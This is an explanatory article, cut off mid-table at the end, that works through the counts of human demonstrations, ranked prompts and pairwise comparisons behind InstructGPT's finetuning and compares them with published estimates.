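# How much human demonstration and preference data InstructGPT-style finetuning required

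## How InstructGPT used human data

InstructGPT is a family of language models that OpenAI released in January 2022. OpenAI built it by further training GPT-3, a model that continues whatever text it receives, on human data so that it would follow instructions. Paid contractors, or labelers, wrote responses to prompts for the model to imitate and ranked responses that models had written. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used about 13,000 written responses (demonstrations) and rankings of responses to about 33,000 prompts for training. The rankings can be split into several hundred thousand pairs of a better and a worse response. The human effort totaled about 20,000 hours, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022).

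These are the amounts OpenAI used, but they don't establish a minimum, because OpenAI published no experiment that trained the same models on half or a tenth of the data. The models might have done nearly as well with less data, or better with more.

### GPT-3 before the human data

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They trained it to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of writing, much of it from the internet. They trained seven smaller versions the same way, the smallest with 125 million parameters. OpenAI made InstructGPT in three sizes, with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters (1.3B, 6B and 175B). The 6B model appears to be the one that Brown and colleagues list at 6.7 billion.

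A model that predicts text does not necessarily do what a prompt asks. Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*, reported an example from Jan Leike, a researcher at OpenAI. GPT-3 might respond to a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old with more requests of the same kind, such as one to explain the big bang. This is a reasonable guess about what comes next on a web page, but it is useless as a reply to a customer.

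Few-shot prompting, which means putting worked examples of the task into the prompt, gave users a partial remedy. Brown and colleagues typically used 10 to 100 examples, as many as would fit, and did not change the model's parameters. InstructGPT's training changed the parameters so that users could give an instruction without examples and get a response to it.

### One prompt through the three stages

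Suppose a customer types, "Explain to a ten-year-old why the sea is salty." This prompt is invented, and a real one might not have been used in all three stages, because OpenAI assembled a separate list of prompts for each. Most of the real prompts came from customers trying an early InstructGPT model on the Playground, OpenAI's web page for experimenting with its models. Labelers wrote the others, which OpenAI needed to get started because users of the original GPT-3 seldom submitted plain instructions.

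**Supervised fine-tuning.** OpenAI hired about 40 labelers through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, and screened them partly on how well their rankings agreed with the researchers' rankings. A labeler reads a prompt, such as a question about why the sea is salty, and writes a good response, explaining that rain washes a little salt out of rocks, rivers carry it to the sea, and the salt stays behind when the water evaporates. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then adjusts GPT-3's parameters to make the labeler's words more probable after that prompt. Over many demonstrations, the model learns to respond to requests in general.

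OpenAI trained its SFT models for 16 passes over the demonstrations. The models overfit after the first pass, predicting unseen demonstrations less well, but Ouyang and colleagues found that further passes still improved human ratings. The versions later trained with reinforcement learning received only two passes, with some of GPT-3's original training text mixed in.

**Reward modeling.** In this example, a model writes four responses to the salt question, and a labeler ranks them from best to worst. Response A is clear and correct. B is correct but discusses dissolved ions. C wrongly attributes the salt to fish, and D only lists more questions about the sea. The labeler ranks them A, B, C, D, which gives six pairwise comparisons, such as A over B and C over D. For InstructGPT, labelers ranked between four and nine responses at a time, most of them from SFT models and some from models already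 trained with reinforcement learning.

The pairs train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. For each pair the training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Here x is the prompt, y_w the response that the labeler preferred, y_l the other response, and r the reward model's score. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts the difference in scores into the predicted probability that a person prefers y_w. If the labeler preferred A, and the reward model scores A at 1.5 and B at 0.5, the difference is 1, the predicted probability is about 73%, and the loss is about 0.31. If the scores were reversed, the probability would fall to about 27% and the loss would rise to about 1.31. Training therefore raises the preferred response's score relative to the other's, most strongly where the model has the order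 wrong. OpenAI averaged this loss over all the pairs from a prompt.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change the result. OpenAI set the zero point by shifting the scores until the labelers' own demonstrations averaged 0. It used a single final reward model, with 6 billion parameters, for all three sizes of InstructGPT. OpenAI therefore used the same 33,000 ranked prompts for all three and did not collect new rankings for each size.

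**Reinforcement learning.** In the last stage, the salt question goes to the policy, the language model that writes the responses. The policy starts as a supervised model. The reward model scores its response, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy's parameters in small steps to make high-scoring responses more likely. A response like A gets a high score and one like D gets a low score, without a person reading either.

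The reward model predicts human preferences imperfectly, so a policy trained only to maximize its scores can drift into text that scores well but reads badly. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty from the score, β log(π_RL(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)), with β set to 0.02. The penalty grows as the policy gives its response y a higher probability than the supervised model would have given it. The final models, which Ouyang and colleagues call InstructGPT, also kept training on GPT-3's pretraining text during this stage, which required no labeling and limited the decline in their performance on standard language tests.

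### The prompts that nobody labeled

The reinforcement learning stage used 31,144 training prompts, all from customers, which Ouyang and colleagues describe as having no human labels. Training ran for 256,000 episodes, so each prompt came up about eight times on average. In each episode, the policy wrote one response to one prompt, and the reward model scored it. A reward model trained on a fixed set of human rankings can score any number of new responses, and this works as long as its scores remain a fair guide to what people like.

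People typed the 31,144 PPO prompts, and the choice of prompts determined which tasks the policy practised, but the prompts are neither demonstrations nor preference data. Some published totals include them anyway. *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) lists InstructGPT at 77,000 "total annotations" in a table comparing the supervision behind various AI systems. The paper does not break the number down, but 13,000 demonstrations, 33,000 ranked prompts and 31,000 unlabeled PPO prompts add up to exactly that. Without the PPO prompts the total is about 46,000, so 77,000 overstates InstructGPT's human data by about two-thirds. The lower total also falls short of the "at least 50K" annotations that the paper's text attributes to InstructGPT and similar systems. The paper's main contrast still holds, since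 its own model, Dromedary, needed fewer than 300 lines of human annotation.

### What the data bought

OpenAI tested the models on prompts from customers whose data it had kept out of training, and asked labelers which responses they preferred. The labelers chose the 175B InstructGPT over the 175B GPT-3 85% of the time (±3 points), and over the 175B GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt 71% of the time (±4). They also preferred the 1.3B InstructGPT to the 175B GPT-3.

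Two of the researchers each spent an hour with GPT-3 looking for text to put before a user's instruction, and OpenAI kept the candidate with the highest reward-model score. Adding this few-shot prompt to GPT-3 reduced the share of comparisons that InstructGPT won from 85% to 71%. Prompting could evidently achieve some of what the labelers' data did. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) similarly describes fine-tuning as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out through prompts alone. If that is right, it helps explain how a fairly small dataset could change the model's behavior so much.

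The demonstrations and the rankings both improved the results. In Ouyang and colleagues' evaluations, plain GPT-3 did worst, GPT-3 with the few-shot prompt did better, the model trained only on demonstrations did better still, and the models also trained using the rankings did best. To check whether InstructGPT had learned only the tastes of its 40 labelers, OpenAI had a second group, who had produced none of the training data, compare the models. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. On tasks where a response should contain only information from the prompt, such as summarizing, InstructGPT's responses contained made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

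OpenAI also fine-tuned the 175B GPT-3 on FLAN and on T0, two collections of public language-processing datasets rewritten as instructions, using roughly a million examples from each. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time (both ±4). Even the model trained on the 13,000 demonstrations alone did slightly better than these two. Ouyang and colleagues point to a mismatch of tasks, since public datasets lean towards classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of what customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Because the datasets differed in kind as well as in size, the number of examples means little without knowing what they contain, and the comparison does not show that 13,000 was the right number.

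### Four units for the same data

InstructGPT's human data can look small or large depending on the unit.

| Unit | What one item is | Amount used to train InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | A prompt with a response that serves as a target to imitate | About 13,000 |
| Ranked prompt | A prompt with a labeler's ordering of four to nine model responses | About 33,000 |
| Comparison | Two responses to the same prompt, with the better one marked | Several hundred thousand |
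| Labor hour | An hour of human feedback | About 20,000 |

Ranked prompts and comparisons are two counts of the same work, so adding them together would double-count it. There are about ten times as many comparisons as ranked prompts. Both counts are correct, but the number of comparisons overstates how much independent information the labelers gave, because all the pairs from one prompt come from a single ranking. Demonstrations involve a different task, since labelers write a response instead of ranking several. Hours put both tasks on one scale and are the natural unit for cost, but they don't measure how many examples a model needs.

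Public accounts of these details have often been imprecise. In Kahn's article, Leike refers to "a few tens of thousands of examples" of human-written text, which is well above 13,000 and fits better if it includes prompts from the later stages. The same article describes reviewers choosing between two responses, but the labelers ranked four to nine. In its January 2022 announcement, OpenAI wrote that the procedure used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining, GPT-3's original training on raw text. The compute figures are consistent with this claim, since training the 175B model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days for the supervised version and 60 for the final one, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3. The data percentage is a poor measure of human effort because it compares paid writing and judgment with text that already existed.

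InstructGPT and a few similar projects later gave rise to a rule of thumb of 10,000 good instructions and 100,000 preferences. The newsletter Interconnects repeats the rule and adds that the scale of data in those early projects now "feels antiquated". The 10,000 figure is close to InstructGPT's number of demonstrations. The 100,000 figure falls between its 33,000 ranked prompts and its several hundred thousand comparisons, and the rule does not define whether a "preference" is a ranked prompt or a comparison.

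## What the figure of 13,000 demonstrations counts

The training set contains exactly 12,725 demonstrations, which Ouyang and colleagues sort by who wrote the prompt. They also list 1,653 validation examples, which OpenAI kept out of training and used to check the models during development.

| Who wrote the prompt | Training | Validation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelers | 11,295 | 1,550 | 12,845 |
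| Customers | 1,430 | 103 | 1,533 |
| Total | 12,725 | 1,653 | 14,378 |

Labelers wrote both the prompts and the responses for 89% of the training examples. The other 1,430 prompts came from customers, at an average of 1.65 per customer, which implies about 870 customers. Adding the validation examples, which OpenAI did not train on, gives 14,378, a fair total for what it collected. These counts exactly match those in the paper's appendix table of prompt and response lengths, so they seem reliable as counts of examples. It is less clear that each of the 12,725 training examples contains a separately written demonstration.

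### Why labelers wrote most of the prompts

Labelers had to write the first prompts because GPT-3's users seldom sent plain instructions. In one of the paper's examples, a user who wants film ideas types a heading and two finished entries for GPT-3 to add to, instead of asking for ideas.

Labelers wrote three kinds of prompt. For a plain prompt, the labeler made up any task, as long as the tasks were varied. For a few-shot prompt, the labeler wrote an instruction with several queries and the right response to each. User-based prompts were based on the uses that applicants described when applying to the waiting list for OpenAI's API, the service through which customers send text to its models. To keep the applications anonymous, a separate labeler turned these uses into vague, high-level tasks, and labelers then wrote prompts to fit them.

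OpenAI trained the first InstructGPT model on this material using only supervised learning, and dates its release to January 2021. This was the early model that customers tried on the Playground. It used only a subset of the final demonstrations, and OpenAI has not published the subset's size.

This history made the demonstration set rather unlike ordinary customer use. The median labeler-written prompt had 324 tokens (short words or pieces of longer ones), compared with 67 for the customer prompts in the same set and 49 for the prompts OpenAI used to test its models. Tasks that should draw only on information in the prompt, such as answering questions about a passage, made up about 27% of the training demonstrations that labelers categorized and about 12% of the test prompts.

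### One instruction, several demonstrations

The few-shot prompts make the count hard to interpret because OpenAI built K training examples from each instruction with K query-response pairs. In each example, the model is trained to produce the response to one query, with the other K − 1 pairs shown as context.

Take K = 5 and an instruction that Ouyang and colleagues use as an illustration, to give the sentiment of a tweet. The labeler writes five tweets (invented here) and marks each one Positive or Negative. OpenAI then has five examples:

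| Example | Pairs shown as context | Tweet to classify | Target response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | My train was early for once | Positive |
| 2 | 1, 3, 4, 5 | Lost my keys again | Negative |
| 3 | 1, 2, 4, 5 | The new bakery is wonderful | Positive |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 5 | Two hours on hold | Negative |
| 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Best concert in years | Positive |

In one writing task, the labeler produced an instruction, five tweets and five one-word responses, which added five demonstrations to the training set. Five plain prompts would also have added five demonstrations, but covering five different tasks. The sentiment examples overlap heavily because each contains the instruction and all five tweets.

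There were therefore fewer than 12,725 separate writing tasks, but no fewer than 12,725 responses, at least under this procedure, because each response serves as the target exactly once.

Elsewhere in the appendix, however, Ouyang and colleagues write that OpenAI made several examples from an instruction by "sampling different sets of few-shot examples". This may loosely describe the same procedure, or it may mean that OpenAI used the same query more than once, with different context each time. In the tweet example, there are 16 ways to choose which of the other four pairs to show, including showing none. The five pairs could then yield up to 80 examples, with each response serving as the target up to 16 times. If OpenAI did anything like this, it would also mean that labelers wrote fewer than 12,725 responses.

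OpenAI has not published the number of distinct instructions, the usual value of K, or the share of labeler-written prompts that were few-shot. If a share f of the 11,295 labeler-written examples came from few-shot instructions, and each of those instructions yielded K examples, the number of distinct instructions from labelers would be

11,295 × (1 − f + f/K)

If half of the labeler-written examples were few-shot (f = 0.5) and K is 5, this comes to 6,777. If all of them were few-shot (f = 1) and K is still 5, it comes to 2,259. Both values of f are guesses, and so is the value of K.

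One hint that the expansion was large is that Ouyang and colleagues use it to explain why the set has so many more labeler-written prompts than customer prompts. For the expansion to explain the whole gap, the average labeler-written instruction would have had to yield about eight examples. That probably takes their explanation too literally, but 12,725 is best treated as a ceiling on the number of different tasks that labelers demonstrated, and the true number could be several times smaller.

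### The volume of text

The amount of text is easier to estimate. The demonstrations averaged 38 tokens on labelers' prompts and 88 tokens on customers' prompts. With the validation examples included, the total is

12,845 × 38 + 1,533 × 88 = 488,110 + 134,904 = 623,014 tokens

or about 0.62 million. The averages are rounded to whole tokens, so the total could be off by about 1%. By the usual rule of thumb that a token is three-quarters of an English word, this is some 470,000 words, about as much as five novels of ordinary length. If the training examples have the same average lengths as the whole set, they account for about 0.56 million of the tokens. Any repetition of responses in the few-shot expansion would make the amount of distinct text smaller.

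Brown and colleagues trained every version of GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, so the demonstrations come to roughly 0.0002% of the pretraining volume. OpenAI's statement that InstructGPT's training used less than 2% as much data as pretraining is true of the demonstrations, but 2% would be 6 billion tokens, far more than they contain. The 2% may instead reflect the pretraining text that OpenAI mixed in during reinforcement learning, with eight pieces for each of the 256,000 episodes. If each piece filled the model's window of about 2,000 tokens, they would add up to some 4 billion tokens, or 1.4% of the pretraining volume.

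Most demonstrations were short. The median length was 18 tokens for responses to labelers' prompts and 39 for responses to customers' prompts, so a typical demonstration was a sentence or two. A quarter of the responses to labelers' prompts had nine tokens or fewer, as one would expect if many were labels such as "Positive". A small number of long responses raise the averages to about twice the medians. Responses to customers' prompts make up 11% of the demonstrations but 22% of their text.

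Ouyang and colleagues print five labeler-written prompts with their demonstrations, chosen from 15 to show a range of tasks. Asked to use the word "serendipity" in a sentence, the labeler wrote one of 14 words. For a shopping list based on a zucchini recipe, the labeler listed nine ingredients without quantities. Asked for one positive and one negative trend from a news passage about employment, the labeler wrote two lines and gave the number of jobless claims as 860,000 instead of 866,000. OpenAI had screened its labelers partly for the quality of their demonstrations, but these were short and evidently written quickly.

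The prompts contain about 5.9 million tokens, far more than the responses. That figure overstates how much labelers wrote, because the few-shot procedure repeats the same text across examples and some prompts include long passages such as news articles.

The prompt lengths also give some reason to doubt the figure of 12,725. Ouyang and colleagues write that they removed prompts longer than about 1,000 tokens, yet their table of lengths includes prompts of up to 2,048. Perhaps they compiled the table before filtering, or filtered the prompts only for some stages of training. If they compiled the table first, they trained the models on fewer than 12,725 demonstrations, but still at least about 9,500, since three-quarters of the training prompts had 632 tokens or fewer.

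### Sixteen passes or two

The SFT models trained for 16 epochs, or passes through the demonstrations. Counting repeats, training used 203,600 examples and about 9 million tokens of demonstrations, from a dataset containing 0.56 million tokens of them.

Ouyang and colleagues do not explain why human ratings kept improving after the models had begun to overfit, but the two can easily happen together. Validation loss, the measure of overfitting, depends on one labeler's exact wording, and a question such as why the sea is salty has many good answers. A model can get worse at predicting the labeler's answer while getting better at writing good answers of its own.

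OpenAI therefore chose its final SFT models by reward model score rather than validation loss. It tried different numbers of epochs and picked the models whose responses scored highest, because those scores predicted human preferences better. OpenAI trained the SFT models only on demonstrations, but the reward model had learned from rankings, so the choice of final models also depended indirectly on ranking data.

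The models that went on to PPO were first trained for two epochs, which comes to only 25,450 presentations of demonstrations, with pretraining text making up 10% of the mix. OpenAI had tested starting models with one and two epochs and with 0%, 10% and 50% pretraining text, and had people rate the resulting models after PPO. Only the 10% mix stood out, and Ouyang and colleagues report that the results after PPO did not seem sensitive to these choices. OpenAI varied the number of epochs but not the number of demonstrations, so the test doesn't show whether a smaller set would have done as well.

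### How OpenAI described the set

OpenAI announced the models in January 2022, Ouyang and colleagues posted their paper in March, and a shorter version appeared at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, later that year. The size of the demonstration set is the same in every account that gives one, but readers would get quite different impressions of where the prompts came from.

| Account | Size of the set | Origin of the prompts |
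|---|---|---|
| Announcement, January 2022 | None given | Customers |
| Main text, March 2022 | About 13,000 | Customers and labelers, with the three kinds of labeler-written prompt explained |
| Main text, NeurIPS version | About 13,000 | Customers and labelers, with no breakdown |
| Appendix tables | 12,725 for training | 89% labelers, 11% customers |

The announcement is the most misleading of these, because in it OpenAI describes the demonstrations as written on prompts that customers had submitted, which is true of only about one in nine. OpenAI also says that the InstructGPT models then on sale were updated versions, trained on the same human data by a slightly different method. The number of demonstrations is therefore the same for the commercial models, although the number of epochs may differ.

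In the NeurIPS version, Ouyang and colleagues say their prompts came mainly from customers, with "a small number" from labelers. That description covers the prompts for all three stages of training together. Labelers wrote 17,918 of those 77,076 training prompts, or 23%, which is more than "a small number" suggests. Labelers wrote most of the prompts for the demonstrations.

One few-shot instruction could become several training examples, but neither version's main text explains this. The March version mentions that labelers wrote several queries and responses for such an instruction, but only the appendix describes how these became separate examples. Anyone who read only the main text would reasonably take 13,000 to be the number of separate tasks that people wrote and answered.

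OpenAI did not release the demonstrations. On the required NeurIPS checklist, Ouyang and colleagues answered "No" to whether they had included the code, data and instructions needed to reproduce their main results. Outside researchers therefore cannot count the distinct instructions or check which of the two descriptions of the few-shot procedure is accurate.

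## From 33,000 ranked prompts to the number of comparisons

The preference data cover more prompts than the demonstrations do, and customers wrote most of those prompts. Ouyang and colleagues list 33,207 prompts with ranked responses for training the reward model and another 17,887 for validation.

| Who wrote the prompt | Training | Validation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelers | 6,623 | 3,488 | 10,111 |
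| Customers | 26,584 | 14,399 | 40,983 |
| Total | 33,207 | 17,887 | 51,094 |

Customers wrote 80% of these training prompts, compared with 11% of the demonstration prompts. They contributed 5.35 prompts each on average, which implies about 5,000 customers. The ranked prompts were therefore closer to everyday use than the demonstration prompts. Their median length was 64 tokens, much closer to the test prompts' median than the demonstration prompts' 283 tokens. About 19% of the ranked prompts were tasks that should use only information in the prompt, a share between those of the demonstrations and the test prompts.

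OpenAI set aside 35% of the ranked prompts for validation, but only 11% of the demonstrations. The customer prompts in the validation set came from about 515 customers, at 28 prompts each, and none of those customers appears in the training set. Labelers ranked the validation responses too, so they ranked responses to 51,094 prompts in total, of which 33,207 were used to train the reward model.

The paper's table of prompt lengths gives the same two counts. The doubt about overlong prompts in the demonstration data applies here too, but the effect would be small. The training prompts have a mean length of 199 tokens and a standard deviation of 334, so at most 15% of them can have exceeded the limit of about 1,000 tokens. Removing those would leave at least 28,000.

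### Deriving the number of pairs

OpenAI has not published the number of pairs or how many prompts had each number of responses, from four to nine. The possible range can still be calculated, because a ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs. Each response is paired with K − 1 others, and dividing by two corrects for counting every pair twice.

| Responses ranked (K) | Pairs per prompt | Pairs if all 33,207 prompts had this K |
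|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 199,242 |
| 5 | 10 | 332,070 |
| 6 | 15 | 498,105 |
| 7 | 21 | 697,347 |
| 8 | 28 | 929,796 |
| 9 | 36 | 1,195,452 |

The training set held between 199,242 and 1,195,452 pairs, before accounting for ties. If all six values of K were equally common, the average would be 19.3 pairs per prompt and the total about 642,000. The paper has no evidence for an even mix, but assuming one gives a reasonable midpoint. These figures also assume one ranking per prompt. A few prompts may have had more, which would raise the figures slightly.

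Ties lower them. OpenAI's labeling interface encouraged labelers to mark two responses as tied when they seemed about equally good, and OpenAI dropped tied pairs from the reward model's training. If a labeler puts response A first, B and C level, and D last, the ranking yields five usable pairs instead of six. With t as the share of pairs that are tied, the number left for training is

33,207 × (average of K(K − 1)/2) × (1 − t)

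The value of t is unknown. If it were 15%, the low figure would fall from 199,242 to about 169,000, the even mix to about 546,000 and the high figure to about 1,016,000. The low figure is therefore not a strict minimum.

InstructGPT dropped ties, so its reward model got no training signal from them, although labelers had done the work of judging them. OpenAI's *WebGPT* (2021), which trained a model to answer questions using a web browser, kept ties as a "soft 50% label", meaning that the reward model should give each response an even chance of winning. The loss on a tied pair is about 0.81 when the scores differ by 1 and falls to its minimum of 0.69 when they are equal, so training pulls the two scores together.

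The only published hint about the total is a remark in the appendix that there were "an order of magnitude" more ranked pairs than prompts. Exactly ten times as many would be 332,070 pairs, which is what five responses per prompt would produce without ties. But people use the phrase loosely, and it would also fit the even mix, which gives 19 times as many pairs as prompts. The evidence is only precise enough to put the total at several hundred thousand.

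A short table would have settled the matter. DeepMind's paper on its dialogue model Sparrow, *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), lists its comparisons by the number of options that people saw:

| Options shown | Comparisons | Pairs from each | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34,589 | 1 | 34,589 |
| 3 | 6,034 | 2 | 12,068 |
| 4 | 32,405 | 3 | 97,215 |
| 5 | 245 | 4 | 980 |
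| Total | 73,273 | | 144,852 |

DeepMind paired the best option with each of the others, so a choice among four gives three pairs instead of the six from a full ranking. The paper does not state the total of 144,852, but readers can calculate it. DeepMind also trained on some additional comparisons. The same calculation for InstructGPT would require the number of prompts at each of the six values of K and the share of ties.

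### Published estimates

The most common error is to say that the reward model learned from 33,000 comparisons. The website Brain Drip correctly describes labelers ranking several responses to each prompt, but then says the dataset had "approximately 33,000 comparison examples". Labelers ranked at least four responses per prompt, not two, so this figure is too low by a factor of six to 36 before accounting for ties, and probably by a factor of ten or more.

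OpenAI's January 2022 announcement describes the data as human-labeled "comparisons between two model outputs". This is accurate for the pairs that enter the training loss but not for the labelers' task. A reader who sees this description alongside the paper's figure of 33,000 will naturally but mistakenly conclude that there were 33,000 pairs.

Other estimates are closer but still too low. A blog post, *InstructGPT and RLHF*, gives its author's own estimate of 120,000 to 180,000 pairs. Even the top of that range is below the 199,242 that four responses per prompt would give. Ties could explain the difference, but only if labelers nearly always ranked just four responses and tied 10% to 40% of the pairs. The estimate also implies only 3.6 to 5.4 times as many pairs as prompts, well short of an order of magnitude.

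The course notes *The Complete InstructGPT Recipe (Ch 4.2.1)* say InstructGPT used about 100,000 preference pairs. That would require labelers to have ranked four responses to every prompt and tied half the pairs. The number probably comes from a description of a general recipe, in which a round number of prompts for a typical project seems to have become a number of pairs for InstructGPT. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, summarizes the standard method from around the time of ChatGPT's release as training a reward model on about 100,000 prompts with pairwise completions. The November 2026 edition adds that the InstructGPT paper used 33,000 prompts. *Notes on RLHF*, a reader's summary of an earlier edition, has "~100K pairwise prompts" in one place and about 100,000 preference pairs in another.

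A much higher range, 300,000 to 1.8 million, has circulated since 2023. It comes from multiplying 50,000 prompts by six and by 36, and 50,000 is close to the 51,094 prompts in the training and validation sets together. The range is about right for all the pairs in labelers' rankings, but both ends are about 50% too high for the pairs used in training.

### Why pairs overstate the evidence

Even an exact count of pairs would overstate how much information the labelers provided. Suppose a labeler ranks four responses in the order A, B, C, D. The ranking yields six pairs, but three of them (A over B, B over C and C over D) determine the other three.

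Four responses form six pairs. If each pair were judged separately, there would be 2⁶ = 64 possible sets of results, but only 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 of them match a ranking of the four responses. Nine responses form 36 pairs, which would have nearly 69 billion possible sets of results, but only 362,880 of them match a ranking.

A pair label carries at most one bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A ranking of K responses without ties carries at most log₂(K!) bits, where K! is the number of possible orders.

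| Responses ranked (K) | Pair labels | Maximum information (bits) | Bits per pair label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 4.6 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 10 | 6.9 | 0.69 |
| 6 | 15 | 9.5 | 0.63 |
| 7 | 21 | 12.3 | 0.59 |
| 8 | 28 | 15.3 | 0.55 |
| 9 | 36 | 18.5 | 0.51 |

Ranking nine responses instead of four produces six times as many pair labels but only four times the maximum information. Under the even mix of K, the 642,000 pairs would carry at most about 371,000 bits. The true amount is smaller because some orders are easy to predict, as when one response is plainly nonsense, and because rankings partly reflect labelers' arbitrary choices.

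Errors in pairs from the same ranking are also correlated. If a labeler ranking four responses misses the error in one that attributes the sea's salt to fish, and ranks it first instead of third, that one oversight reverses two of the six pairs. In a ranking of nine, moving the worst response to the top reverses eight of the 36. If the pairs were collected separately, the same number of wrong labels would come from more independent mistakes, which would tend to cancel out over many examples.

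All the pairs from one ranking concern the same prompt, which is a further limit that the number of bits doesn't reflect. Ranking nine responses to a request for a poem about frogs teaches the reward model a lot about frog poems but nothing directly about summarizing a contract. The dataset covers at most 33,207 requests, however many responses labelers ranked for each.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, examined what is lost by splitting rankings into pairs. They used a standard model of ranking, the Plackett–Luce model, in which the labeler picks the best response, then the best of those left, and so on. Write a, b, c and d for the exponentials of the four responses' reward scores. The probability of the order A, B, C, D is then

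a/(a + b + c + d) × b/(b + c + d) × c/(c + d)

This formula treats the ranking of A above the other three responses as one choice among four. InstructGPT's method splits that ranking into three pairs, A over B, A over C and A over D, and scores each as though it were a separate comparison. With only two responses, the formula reduces to the pairwise probability in InstructGPT's loss.

Zhu and colleagues proved that both methods converge on the right reward function as rankings accumulate, but that fitting whole rankings is more efficient, meaning that its estimates vary less for the same large number of rankings. Simulations agreed with the theory. In both cases the bound on the estimation error, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ, has the form

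C × √((d + log(1/δ))/n)

where C is a constant, d is now the number of features that the reward depends on, and n is the number of rankings. The sample size in this formula is the count of rankings, whatever number of pairs each one contains. To halve the bound, a project would need four times as many rankings.

These proofs assume that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, which amounts to training only the last layer of the reward model. OpenAI trained the whole network, so we can't infer from them how much InstructGPT lost by using pairs, but they are still a reason to count rankings. Developers have also used the whole-ranking loss, and Lambert cites the early open models Starling 7B and 34B as examples.

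### What happened when OpenAI shuffled the pairs

When OpenAI shuffled all the pairs into one dataset and treated each as a separate example, the reward model overfit after a single pass because the pairs were not independent.

The model overfits because it trains on the same responses repeatedly. In a ranking of nine, each response belongs to eight pairs. After shuffling, the model updates its parameters on that response at eight different points in training. It can lower its loss by memorizing that the response tends to win, without learning what makes a response good. One pass through the shuffled pairs therefore resembles three passes through the responses when each ranking contains four, and eight passes when each contains nine.

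OpenAI trained the reward model for only one pass over the comparison data because its validation performance got visibly worse with more. With the demonstrations, extra passes still improved human ratings.

The remedy was to keep all the pairs from a prompt together as one batch element, the unit that training processes at a time. For a prompt with nine responses, the procedure runs as follows:

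1. The reward model scores each of the nine responses once.
2. The training program computes the loss for each of the 36 pairs from those nine scores.
3. It averages the 36 losses, so that the prompt contributes one number.
4. It combines the results from 64 prompts and adjusts the model's parameters once.

Each response still takes part in eight comparisons, but they all contribute to the same parameter update. Ouyang and colleagues report that the model no longer overfit and that its accuracy on validation data was much better, though they give no figures. The method also saves computation, because the model processes nine responses instead of 36 pairs. A batch of 64 prompts could hold up to 2,304 pairs, and the training run took about 519 updates.

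This is good evidence against treating pairs as the sample size. OpenAI had the same labels in both cases, but the model did worse when OpenAI treated them as independent in training.

Averaging also gives every prompt the same weight in the reward model's loss. Without it, as Lambert points out, prompts with more responses would dominate because they generate more pairs. A prompt with nine responses would have six times the weight of a prompt with four. Equal weighting arguably goes too far the other way, since a ranking of nine responses can carry four times as much information as a ranking of four. For the same reason, the number of ranked prompts understates the evidence they provide.

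### How far the labelers agreed

To save money, OpenAI usually had only one labeler rank each set of responses, so most sets had no second ranking that could correct a careless one or reveal a real difference in taste. If three people had ranked every set, the same labeling effort would have covered about 11,000 training prompts instead of 33,000.

Ouyang and colleagues found that the labelers who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time (±1.5 points). This is well above the 50% expected from random choices between two responses, but far from unanimous. It is also typical for the task. In an earlier OpenAI project on summarization, the researchers themselves agreed only 73% of the time (±4 points).

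The second group of labelers, who had produced no training data, agreed with one another more often, at 77.3% (±1.3), even though OpenAI had screened the training labelers but not this group. The gap does not show that screening was useless, because the groups may have judged different responses, and some pairs are easier to judge than others. It does suggest that the training labelers' disagreements had more to do with the difficulty of the judgments than with poor selection of labelers.

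OpenAI also tested whether a reward model could predict the preferences of labelers whose rankings it had not been trained on. It split the labelers into five groups and trained reward models on the rankings from four, leaving out a different group each time and repeating the process with three random seeds. The models predicted the preferences of labelers in their training groups with 72.4% accuracy (±0.4) and those of the omitted group with 69.6% (±0.9).

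Despite the 2.8-point drop, the models kept about seven-eighths of their advantage over guessing when tested on new labelers. Most of what they had learned was therefore common to the labelers. But all five groups had passed the same screening and worked from the same instructions, so the test shows little about how well the reward model would predict the preferences of customers or the public. It also does not show how accuracy depends on the amount of data, because every model trained on data from roughly four-fifths of the labelers.

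The reward model's accuracy of 72.4% is almost the same as the labelers' agreement with one another, but this does not show that the model had reached the limit of possible accuracy, because a model can match labelers more often than they match each other. Suppose that a share p of labelers prefers the more popular of two responses. Two random labelers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², while a perfect model, which always picks the more popular response, matches a random labeler with probability p.

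If p were the same for every pair, agreement of 72.6% would imply a p of about 84%, and a perfect model would be right 84% of the time. At the other extreme, if everyone agreed on 45% of the pairs and split evenly on the rest, agreement would again be about 73%, but a perfect model would be right only 73% of the time. Real pairs are presumably a mixture, so the ceiling lies somewhere between 73% and 84%, provided that the pairs used to measure agreement resemble those used to test the models. InstructGPT's reward model may therefore have had almost no room to improve, or as much as 11 points. Repeated labels on the same pairs would have helped narrow this range, but OpenAI collected few of them.

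### Which unit to use

The right count depends on what it is for.

| Purpose | Suitable unit | InstructGPT figure |
|---|---|---|
| Describing the training set | Ranked prompts, with the range of K | 33,207, with K from 4 to 9 |
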